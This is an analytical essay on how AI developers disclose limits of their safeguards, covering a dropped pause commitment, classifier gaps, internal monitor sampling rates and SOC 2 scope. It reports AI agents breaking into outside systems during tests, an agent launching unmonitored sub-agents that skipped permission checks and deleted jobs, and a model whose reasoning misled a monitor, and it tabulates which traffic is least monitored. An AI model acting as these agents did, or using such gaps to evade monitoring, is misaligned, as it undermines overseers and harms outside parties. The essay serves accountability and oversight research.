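Redlines are most useful for small edits, and there was none for the largest change to the policy, version 3.0, a complete rewrite published in February 2026. Version 2.2 had committed Anthropic to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it had the safeguards a model required. Gallagher reports that version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause development in such cases. Anthropic's entry for version 3.0 on the updates page links to its reasons for the rewrite and describes additions such as regular risk reports, but does not mention the pause. The entry for version 3.1, in April, clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever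 it thinks this appropriate. Someone who read only these entries would not have learned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause.

Anthropic had a serious reason for the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Any conditional promise has this weakness. The company usually runs the tests itself, and the more burdensome the safeguard, the more the company gains by finding that its model does not meet the condition.

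The updates page deals better with ambiguous wording. After version 3.0 came out, readers pointed out that a threshold about doubling the rate of AI progress could refer either to the capabilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers. About five weeks later, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities. Version 2.2 of its policy had a less reassuring rule for cases that arise before such a correction. The company followed the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and aimed to clarify the wording in the next update. OpenAI did roughly the same with GPT-5.3-Codex.

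### The narrowing of Fable 5's biology classifier

Companies also narrow controls without changing their frameworks. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic switched to a more selective classifier, which produced the 85% drop in referrals to a weaker model.

Anthropic had deliberately made the first classifier broad. Dangerous and useful biology can look much the same. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that separates the two takes time to develop, and Anthropic estimated that waiting for one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for all users, even those who never ask about biology. Anthropic therefore launched the model with a wide safety margin, knowing that the classifier would block many harmless questions, and spent the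 summer rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it.

Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework. It still refers dual-use questions, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, to the weaker model. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

A company that doesn't know exactly where the danger lies is probably right to start with a broad classifier and narrow it later. Users complain when a classifier blocks too much, but the company may not notice that it blocks too little until someone has misused the model.

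The 85% drop in referred biology questions is mainly a measure of convenience, and it doesn't show how many harmful questions the classifier still catches. Suppose the old classifier referred 1,000 questions a day, including 10 from people trying to do harm, and the new one refers 150. Those 150 could include all 10 harmful questions or none of them. To tell which, a reader needs the share of harmful questions that the classifier catches before and after the change. Anthropic reports only that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

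The model that receives the blocked questions had also changed, from Claude Opus 4.8 at launch to Claude Opus 5 by August. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't give a malicious user as much help, but it does not compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8. If Opus 5 is more capable in biology than Opus 4.8, the safeguard became weaker even for the questions it still blocks.

Anthropic disclosed this change much more clearly than it disclosed the insider exclusion. It published a separate announcement with its reasons, a figure and a list of topics that remain blocked. The title, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, is fair if the new classifier catches as much harmful content as the old one. But a customer who saw only the title could easily think Fable 5 had become harder to misuse, when the main change was that it answered more questions.

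### If rivals do less

Some frameworks also allow a company to lower its safeguards because of what its competitors do. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman compared these clauses in four companies' policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies, so the table describes the clauses as they stood then.

| Company | When it could lower its safeguards | What the clause promised to announce |
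|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It could rigorously confirm that another developer had built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | That it was making the adjustment, with information showing that its own safeguards were still stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic | Another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and this posed a serious risk to the world | The overall level of risk from AI systems, including Anthropic's |
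| Google DeepMind | Its adoption of the measures "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones | Nothing |
| xAI | No such clause | Not applicable |

The argument for these clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The danger is that each company will lower its safeguards because another has done so. OpenAI tried to prevent this by promising to stay more protective than the other developer and to make no adjustment that meaningfully increased the overall risk. The first promise alone would allow a company to lower its safeguards a long way, because it would only have to do better than the least careful developer. Anthropic set no minimum. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a situation, and promised to press the US government to regulate.

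The promised announcements also differ. OpenAI would have to admit that it was lowering its safeguards. Anthropic's clause required it only to acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed, although it would probably have had to disclose the decision under its general promise to publish policy changes. Google DeepMind would not have broken any promise in its clause by deciding not to adopt a measure. None of the three clauses required the company to specify which models or users would lose protection.

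OpenAI promises a public acknowledgement only when it lowers the level of safeguards it requires. But it also has its advisory group consider the risk that already exists from other companies' models when the group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore judge OpenAI's safeguards good enough for a release partly because a rival's are weak, and OpenAI's promise would not require it to disclose this.

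## Contractor traffic, internal use and sampled monitoring

A company can disclose only the limits it knows about. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for about 50,000 people for eleven months without the company noticing, so its public documents from that time did not mention the gap. Anthropic disclosed it on August 14, 2026, in its second risk report. The report also gave figures for how much of its internal AI use Anthropic monitors.

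### Eleven months without biological classifiers

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use those judgements in training. Anthropic's contractors come from outside vendors and use the models through what it calls human feedback platforms. When Anthropic released its first model with blocking classifiers against biological weapons, in May 2025, the classifiers ran on its public products but not on these platforms, where they stayed off until April 2026. According to The Next Web, contractors had around 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Some contractors only rated a fixed set of answers, but the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations.

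The cause was a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. On the contractors' traffic, it stopped the classifiers from blocking anything. It also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, which probably helps explain why the gap lasted so long. If the alerts had kept coming, a reviewer might have asked why those conversations had continued. Without them, the contractors' traffic looked the same as traffic with no dangerous requests. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, argues that a control failure that also silences its own logging is not minor, whatever its consequences.

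Vetting did not make up for the missing classifiers. The vendors screened the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors could not have stopped even attackers with few resources. It adds in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have found work with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer (someone who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix it). Anthropic checks the organisations it exempts, but these 50,000 contractors had, in effect, the same exemption without that check.

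### The search through old conversations

Anthropic still had transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which use the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations touched on potentially dual-use topics.

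This is decent evidence that contractors were not asking for help with weapons in large numbers. Its strength depends on what share of harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would have flagged, which neither The Next Web nor rud.is reports.

The red-teaming transcripts are a bigger problem. A malicious person with a red-teaming job would have had an excuse to write dangerous requests, so their transcripts would be among the 378, not the 62. Anthropic's staff read only 30 of the 378, although reading the rest would not have taken very long. Even if they always recognise misuse, finding none in a random sample of 30 is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with as many as 34 of the 378 being misuse.

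Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and someone building a weapon would need help over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of about 2,660 each, so a contractor could have had plenty of help through short conversations over eleven months. A review that judged each transcript separately could miss someone who spread the work over fifty of them. Anthropic makes the same point when it defends keeping customers' data for 30 days.

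The conclusion is probably still right, mainly because very few people want to build such weapons. But that would have been equally true without Anthropic's classifiers, so it is weak evidence of how well the company had protected its models.

### Why one gap suggests others

Anthropic drew a broader lesson from the discovery. It now believes there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

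This inference is sound, because the length of the gap is evidence about how quickly the company finds such mistakes. If gaps open at a rate of λ a year and each stays open for D years on average, then about λ·D of them are open at any given time. For a hypothetical company that creates two gaps a year, that means about 1.8 open gaps if each lasts eleven months, but about 0.17 if each lasts one month. Eleven months may underestimate D for Anthropic, since any gap it has not yet found is still getting longer.

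Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is worried about the right thing. If someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers were not running, rather than a jailbreak. Tests such as bug bounties, which mostly pay people to beat a running classifier, might not find such a route.

Another incident on the same platforms came to light in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biological classifiers in place. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, after it had been open for several weeks, and contained the problem within 90 minutes. It found that the contractors had taken no model weights and reached no customer data. The response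 was fast, but its speed doesn't show how long the company takes to notice such a problem.

### What Anthropic had told the public

This section assesses Anthropic's earlier statements about its biological safeguards separately, because they differ in whether they could have been false, incomplete or merely unverified.

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report was accurate for the products that customers used, but it did not fully describe who could reach the model and under what protection. In the report, Anthropic said that it would "continually monitor the sufficiency of our safeguards". It did keep testing the classifiers, but its checks did not reveal that no classifier covered one large group of users.

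The first risk report, in February 2026, is harder to defend. Anthropic presented it as "a risk assessment of Anthropic's activities as a whole" and said it considered all the company's models, including those used only internally. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The February statement about scope was therefore false, though there is no reason to think it was dishonest. The undiscovered flag doesn't explain the omission. Anthropic knew that tens of thousands of outsiders were talking to its models through these platforms, and a report on all its activities should have covered them even if every classifier had been working.

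The February summary also lists "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections. This was true of customers with approved exemptions, but not of about 50,000 other people whose traffic also skipped the classifiers. Anthropic almost certainly meant "users" to refer only to the customers, but readers had no way of knowing that the other group existed.

The overall rating is a judgement, so "unverified" fits it better than "false". In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, it revised its rating of the February risk to "low". Correcting the old rating as well as issuing a new one is good practice, because it shows that the gap was serious enough to change the company's view. The size of that change is unclear, because "very low" and "low" seem to have no strict definitions,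 as Mowshowitz points out about the report's misalignment ratings.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers only one section of the February report, the one on AI that automates research. METR saw some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for that risk. On its page about the review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly. The review was critical and apparently useful, but it did not cover the biological classifiers, which were still off for contractors when the report came out. The statement "METR reviewed our risk report" would have been true, but without the review's scope it might have wrongly reassured readers about those classifiers.

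Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an outside review of risk reports. The trust did not request one for the August report.

The two reports are also hard to compare on novel weapons, meaning those far more destructive than any in the past, because Anthropic revised its threshold for this risk in May, between the two reports. According to The Next Web, the old threshold applied to AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new one applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report says that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one, and someone who read only that the models were below the threshold would miss that possibility.

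### Sampling rates for internal use

Anthropic monitors internal use mainly for a different danger: AI agents working on the company's own systems might sabotage their tasks, weaken security or hide what they are doing. In its February summary, it listed "internal monitoring and security controls" as a protection against this but gave no figures. In an April risk document, it said it hoped to "improve the coverage of internal monitoring", so a reader could infer that coverage was incomplete.

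The August report gives the actual rates for two automated monitors that work after the fact. One uses Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only what the model wrote, including its reasoning. The other uses Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt. The first three columns of the table follow the passages Mowshowitz quotes and the summary by rud.is. The last column applies the detection formula given earlier, generously assuming that the monitor recognises every harmful action it sees and that sampling is independent.

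| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked | Harmful actions before a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Output only | All | 1 |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 59 |
| Potentially impactful tool calls from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 11 |
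| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | An extra 0.02%, not consistently | About 15,000 |

The monitor that reads prompts also checks everything the first monitor flags. According to rud.is, roughly half of the text from agent software reaches the prompt monitor at some point.

These rates are far more informative than "we monitor internal use". They show that Anthropic sensibly concentrates its monitoring on coding agents whose actions could do damage. A single harmful action in the 0.2% category has at most a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. Readers cannot calculate overall coverage from the table, however, because it does not give each category's share of traffic.

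Even the first row does not cover everyone, because both monitors apply to "most internal users". Anthropic also excludes some uses other than coding, although it logs most of that traffic. Logging still helps when no monitor reads the log, because the company can review it later, as it did with the contractors' conversations. Mowshowitz objects that the system leaves out steps in which a model uses no tools. A model could use those steps to plan, or to try to persuade the person it is working with. The small sample of all traffic would presumably include some of these steps, but too few to provide much assurance.

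The low sampling rates have already mattered. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and rud.is reports that all of those incidents happened in the category sampled at 0.2%. That description fits the incidents in Anthropic's own tests better than those in the tests the UK AI Security Institute ran itself. Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so one run could contain many harmful actions. At a rate of 0.2%, a perfect monitor would have about an 18% chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful actions, and about a 63% chance with 500. Sampling at this rate therefore has some value against a long attack but is a poor way to catch a short one.

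More sampling alone would not have been enough. In a later assessment of these incidents, Anthropic (2026) tested newer offline monitors on the transcripts. The monitors caught all but one of the incidents it examined in depth. Even if they had checked every transcript, they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered the most worrying. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic found that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

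The chance of detection also depends on a second stage, which filters out false alarms and passes the most concerning cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. Mowshowitz reports that this stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases tested it also discards most of the true alerts. If it discards half of the true alerts at random, the number in the first row of the table rises from 1 to 5, and the others roughly double. If it consistently discards alerts about one kind of attempt, that kind will never be detected, however many attempts there are.

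Anthropic admits that the uncovered use follows patterns a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It left the details out of the public version to keep them out of search results and training data, which is a good reason to withhold them. Publishing the sampling rates is less risky, because knowing that a monitor checks 25% of actions doesn't reveal which 25%. It still carries some risk, because the table also shows which kinds of traffic are monitored least.

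A member of METR's staff spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None was as severe as the ones the company already knew about. Mowshowitz first found this reassuring but then changed his mind, because it meant the worst weaknesses were already known and still there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found gaps in the coverage of internal monitoring, so Anthropic is not unusual.

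In one incident in the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents without the usual permission checks, and nothing monitored those either. Anthropic learned about the agents only after one of them deleted a large number of other jobs.

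Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because there is no record to check. The lack of coverage therefore delayed detection and left Anthropic unable to rule out the more worrying explanation. New blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, but at the time of the report offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of such sensitive systems. Alongside a wider expansion of its monitoring, Anthropic said at the end of August that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

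### Models that only the company uses

Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. The August report describes two such models at Anthropic. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and its existence made news, including in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

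Model 2's lead varies by test. On Anthropic's general capability index, it leads by about 1.5 points, with wide error bars. The lead is clearer on a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Mowshowitz guesses that the company built Model 2 for internal research and did not bother with some general skills, which would explain the difference between the tests.

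Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a public release. The review before internal use was much shorter and consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Anthropic also started with a limited deployment in places with better controls. It acknowledges that the evidence in such an early review comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, versions of a model saved earlier in training.

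A shorter review is defensible for some risks. For example, a model that only employees can use doesn't need the same testing for whether it would help members of the public with a weapon. But misalignment is a reason to review an internal model earlier, because the model may work on the company's code, its training data and its next models. Mowshowitz therefore suggests that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use. He accepts Anthropic's argument that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely, but on the assumption that Model 2 resembles earlier Claude models. Full testing would have checked that assumption directly.

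A model that is only used internally can also affect people outside the company. One of the models that broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests was a general-purpose research model that Anthropic had never released. The outsiders affected could not have learned from a system card that the model existed. The risk report is useful here because the public would probably not know about Model 2 without it.

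### The search for cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's search for those break-ins is another example of incomplete coverage. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and identified three incidents across six runs.

The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed at the time that Claude could have obtained internet access, though a reader could easily think the company had checked everything relevant. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find these runs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

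The July announcement correctly claimed three incidents among the runs reviewed, but it was incomplete. The error was in selecting which transcripts to review. The fourth incident was not among the 141,006 transcripts selected, so reading them more carefully would not have found it.

The number was also open to misreading. Mowshowitz describes it as 141,006 occasions on which the AI had unintended internet access, but Anthropic had said only that access was possible in those runs. Members of the US Congress asked better questions in a follow-up letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. It turned out that Anthropic could not affirm this.

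Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. The new set included all transcripts from the team that tests its models' most dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of agents started by other agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

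This is much stronger evidence than the first search. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check, but four is a small test and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. The new set contains "many" non-cyber evaluations, not all of them, and the result does not exclude less severe cases. Claude was also the reader at the second stage, and the Mythos 5 transcript had shown that a model's reasoning can mislead an AI monitor.

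METR may be able to settle some of this. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. Preparing for the investigation already exposed the flaw in the first search.

Anthropic also withdrew its July claim that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Both corrections concern statements the company made in a hurry. Disclosing early is probably still better than waiting for a complete search, as long as the first announcement explains how the company chose what to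 search.

### Candour or unchecked assurances

These disclosures could suggest that Anthropic is unusually candid. Mowshowitz, who had doubted the value of risk reports, came to a moderately positive view because the company had voluntarily revealed many embarrassing failures. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and published its review of the report. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for redacting an important incident in full. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

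A less flattering reading is that Anthropic's earlier assurances assumed coverage that nobody had checked. This is now hard to dispute for the human feedback platforms, because Anthropic itself changed the February rating. The February report assessed the classifiers without establishing that they ran for everyone who could use the models. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it searched a set of transcripts without establishing that the set was complete.

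The two readings are compatible because one concerns Anthropic's honesty in August and the other concerns the reliability of its earlier statements. The evidence for unchecked coverage is stronger than the evidence for candour, since outsiders see only the failures that the company chose to publish. Mowshowitz makes his positive view conditional on those failures being representative, and the redacted incident gives some reason to doubt that they are. Still, a company that mainly wanted to look good would probably not have volunteered the figure of 133 million exchanges.

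It is less clear that other companies lack this candour. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools, which is a similar but less detailed admission. A company that has disclosed no gap in its classifiers may have none, may not have looked, or may have found one and kept quiet. Anthropic says it published its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same ones. Until they report having checked, readers have little reason to trust their statements about coverage more than Anthropic's February statements deserved. Customers who moved to a quieter company because of the August report would be rewarding silence, which is weak evidence of safety.

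## What SOC 2 reports and certificates cover

Business customers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on controls that the supplier has described. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR all have such reports. The reports state fairly precisely what they cover, but the badges and one-line summaries that most people see usually don't.

### How a SOC 2 examination works

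The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. The company under examination makes most of the decisions about scope before the auditor starts. According to *SOC2* (2025), a guide by the accounting firm KPMG, management decides which services and which system to include, which categories of criteria to use, whether to have a Type 1 or Type 2 examination, what dates to cover and how to treat suppliers.

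The SOC 2 categories are security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Security is the usual minimum, and the company chooses whether to add the others. Two companies can therefore both "have SOC 2" even if an auditor examined privacy at only one.

Management writes a description of the system and its controls, and asserts in writing that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The auditor gives an opinion on that system only. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a reference table on the US Department of Labor's website, a SOC 2 examination generally covers a system that provides services, not the whole organisation. A company with ten products can therefore get a clean opinion on one and leave out the other nine.

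A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and includes the auditor's tests and results. For example, the software company OneTrust (2025) has a Type 2 report for October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025. Suppose a company requires managers to review everyone's access each quarter. For a Type 1 report, the auditor asks whether the company has set up such a review and whether it would achieve its purpose. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also asks for records of the reviews.

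If a test shows that a control did not work as described, the auditor lists an exception. A report can contain several exceptions and still have a clean opinion, because the auditor may decide they were too minor to matter overall. If they were serious, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which means the controls were satisfactory except in some stated respect. A customer who asks only whether the supplier "passed" will not hear about the exceptions.

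Auditors usually test samples, so a control can also fail without producing an exception. Suppose 5% of a company's new accounts lack the required approval, and the auditor checks 25 new accounts at random. The chance that all 25 have the approval is 0.95^25, or about 28%. This is one reason the auditor's opinion offers "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty.

Most companies that run online services depend on suppliers, such as a cloud provider. Under the inclusive method, the description and the examination cover the supplier's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, both exclude those controls, and the description states only what the company assumes the supplier does. A report may also list controls that the company leaves to its customers, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. If a customer leaves those accounts open, the company's clean opinion gives the customer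 little protection against a former employee.

KPMG says that companies typically aim to issue a report 30 to 45 days after the period it covers ends, so even a new report is a little out of date. For the time since that period, a company may give customers a bridge letter stating that its controls have not changed materially. Management writes this letter and the auditor does not examine it, so only the report's account of the earlier period is audited.

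### METR's report as an example

METR handles unreleased models and confidential information from AI companies, so those companies have good reason to ask about its security. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report on the platform METR uses to run evaluations of AI models. It is public, whereas customers have to request access to OpenAI's.

| Part of the scope | What the auditor examined | What the examination left out |
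|---|---|---|
| System | The production version of the evaluation platform | Developer sandboxes, non-production accounts and anything that supports the platform only indirectly |
| Criteria | Security | Availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy |
| Time | August 1, 2025 | Every other date |
| Controls | Their design | Whether they worked over time |
| Cloud hosting | The controls METR assumes Amazon Web Services (AWS) has | The controls AWS actually has |

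The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date" and if AWS did its part. The first condition is normal for a Type 1 report, but it means the auditor assumed that the controls worked, which is probably what customers most want to know.

METR's description lists two duties for AWS: guarding its data centres and destroying old hardware. This list seems short, since METR also uses AWS for databases, permissions and the software that runs its evaluations. METR lists no control of its own for physical access to the servers and assigns that whole criterion to AWS. METR reviews AWS's SOC 2 report each year, but a customer who wanted evidence about AWS would have to read that report too, and check its boundary, dates and exceptions.

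AWS is also the only supplier METR treats this way. METR's software list includes Auth0 for managing logins, Hugging Face for access to models and datasets, and OpenAI, described only as an "AI tool". METR commits to reviewing its critical vendors at least once a year, but the auditor gave no opinion on the controls at any of these companies.

Insight Assurance did not examine METR against the separate criteria for confidentiality, though a reader could easily assume that it had. This may surprise AI companies that share secrets with METR. The omission matters less than it might seem, because the security category includes protection against unauthorised access, and METR says it uses code names, separates teams and provides confidentiality training.

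Insight Assurance signed the report on December 16, 2025, four and a half months after the date it covers. In its description, METR disclosed that it had since moved from an older evaluation tool to the one named in the report's title, and stated that no significant incidents had affected its services since August. These statements are more recent, but they are METR's own and don't change the date the opinion covers. A section near the end introduces the controls with the phrase "throughout the period August 1, 2025". This looks like wording left over from a Type 2 report, and someone reading quickly might think the auditor had tested the controls over a period.

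Two later incidents show what a customer may not learn from such a report. METR (2026) disclosed in August that an attacker had stolen an API key in March from a cloud machine a researcher had set up personally. The researcher had used AI to write the application running on it, and a flaw in the code silently turned off the login check. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. METR does not state whether the machine was inside the SOC 2 boundary, but it probably was not, because METR responded by tightening its rules on putting credentials on "non-METR infrastructure", and the description excludes sandboxes and non-production accounts. In that case, the attacker could have stolen the key even with every control in the SOC 2 report working.

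In May, a bug in METR's public website for viewing transcripts exposed a way to query a database containing unpublished data. The database also included some sensitive model data that should not have been there. METR found no sign that attackers had discovered the bug. According to the SOC 2 description, the platform includes a web viewer, but users can reach the platform's web pages only through METR's private network. The public viewer may have been a separate system, or METR may have changed the platform since August 2025.

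Neither incident contradicts the auditor's opinion, which concerned a different date and possibly different systems. METR also found no evidence that anyone had accessed sensitive information in either case. But a partner who took "SOC 2" to describe METR's security in 2026 would have read too much into it. In a post on confidentiality, METR (2026) refers to "our SOC 2 Type I certification", and it used the same phrase when it disclosed the incidents. "Certification" suggests that METR met a standard and continues to meet it, but the auditor gave an opinion on the design of one system's controls on one day.

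### What OpenAI and Anthropic include

OpenAI publishes a list of the products its attestations cover, which is better than most safeguard disclosures in system cards. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), dated July 28, shows which of eight business products are in scope for each of three frameworks: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 27701 for privacy. Six of the products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex, are in scope for all three. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, are each in scope for only two. Two government products have a separate list. The plans that individuals buy appear on neither list.

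A blank space in the list means "not in scope or not applicable", which is a small flaw because it combines two different cases. A customer may need to look into a product that no auditor has examined, but not one to which the framework doesn't apply.

OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where business customers request the report, is less precise. Its introduction reads "Our products are covered in our SOC 2 Type 2 report", without specifying which ones. A school that allowed teachers to use personal ChatGPT accounts could take this to mean that the report covers those accounts. Further down, OpenAI gives the period of the latest report, July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, and directs readers to the product list. Replacing "Our products" with "The products listed here" would make the introduction accurate.

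OpenAI's latest report picks up where the previous one ended, on June 30, 2025, but it does not cover how the controls worked after June 2026. OpenAI published its cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 in September and November. If both models run on systems with the same access rules and encryption as before, which they may, the report is still useful evidence, but it does not show that an auditor checked those controls while the new models were running.

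OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It omits processing integrity, the category that sounds most relevant to whether an AI system gives correct answers. Adding it would probably help less than its name suggests, because the auditor would check the system against OpenAI's own commitments about processing. A model could meet commitments to return every answer promptly, completely and to the right customer, and still explain how to make a weapon.

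Anthropic's help page for commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, ISO 27001, and the AI management standard ISO 42001. It refers users of the Free, Pro and Max plans to another page. Coverage therefore depends on the account as well as the software. Someone who uses the coding tool Claude Code through a Max plan counts as a consumer, even if they use it at work. The commercial page doesn't give the period covered by the SOC 2 report, the categories assessed or how suppliers are treated. Customers have to go to Anthropic's trust portal for those details.

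The help page also does not mention Claude on other companies' clouds. Anthropic's report, even with no exceptions, would not be enough for a customer who uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock. That customer would need Amazon's SOC 2 report for the parts that Amazon runs, and would need to check that it covers Bedrock. The same applies to Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

### ISO certificates

A certification body issues an ISO 27001 certificate after checking an organisation's information security management system (its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling security risks) against the international standard. The certificate applies only to the services, locations or activities named in its scope statement. ISO 42001 is the equivalent standard for managing AI.

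OpenAI's announcement of its ISO 27001 certificate is a good example of a scope statement. It describes a management system for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The product list from July 2026 includes more services, such as Codex and ChatGPT for Healthcare, so the scope has presumably grown. The announcement and the list are both still online, and a customer who finds only the announcement will miss the services added later. The portal's introduction calls OpenAI's products "certified", although the standard applies to how the company manages security, not to the products.

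ISO 42001 is easier to mistake for evidence about models because it has "AI" in its title. In a Transparency Hub document, Anthropic lists its certificate alongside pre-deployment testing and says that such certifications provide "independent validation" of its risk frameworks. This is fair if it means that an outside party has checked that Anthropic has an organised process for managing AI risks, but too strong if readers take it to mean that someone has checked whether the process reaches the right conclusions. A company that runs a biology classifier on every request and a company that has no such classifier could both hold the certificate.

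### How people misread a badge

AICPA's logo rules allow some of these misunderstandings. AICPA's *SOC Logos for Service Organizations* (2026) lets any service company with a SOC 1, SOC 2 or SOC 3 report use the general logo. A SOC 1 report is about controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, so the logo alone doesn't show that an auditor has examined any system's security. AICPA also has a SOC 2 logo, which fixes this problem but doesn't identify the product, period or categories the report covers.

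A company can also display the logo long after its controls were assessed. A notice reproduced in Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant to Security* (2024) allows a company to use the general logo for twelve months after the date of the report. The twelve months start when the auditor signs the report, not on the date or at the end of the period that the auditor examined. A company with METR's dates could display the logo until December 2026, sixteen months after the single day on which its auditor assessed the controls. Probo (2026), a compliance vendor, advises companies to take the logo down after a qualified opinion. If companies follow this advice, the logo is some evidence of an unqualified opinion, but the report can still contain exceptions that the logo doesn't show.

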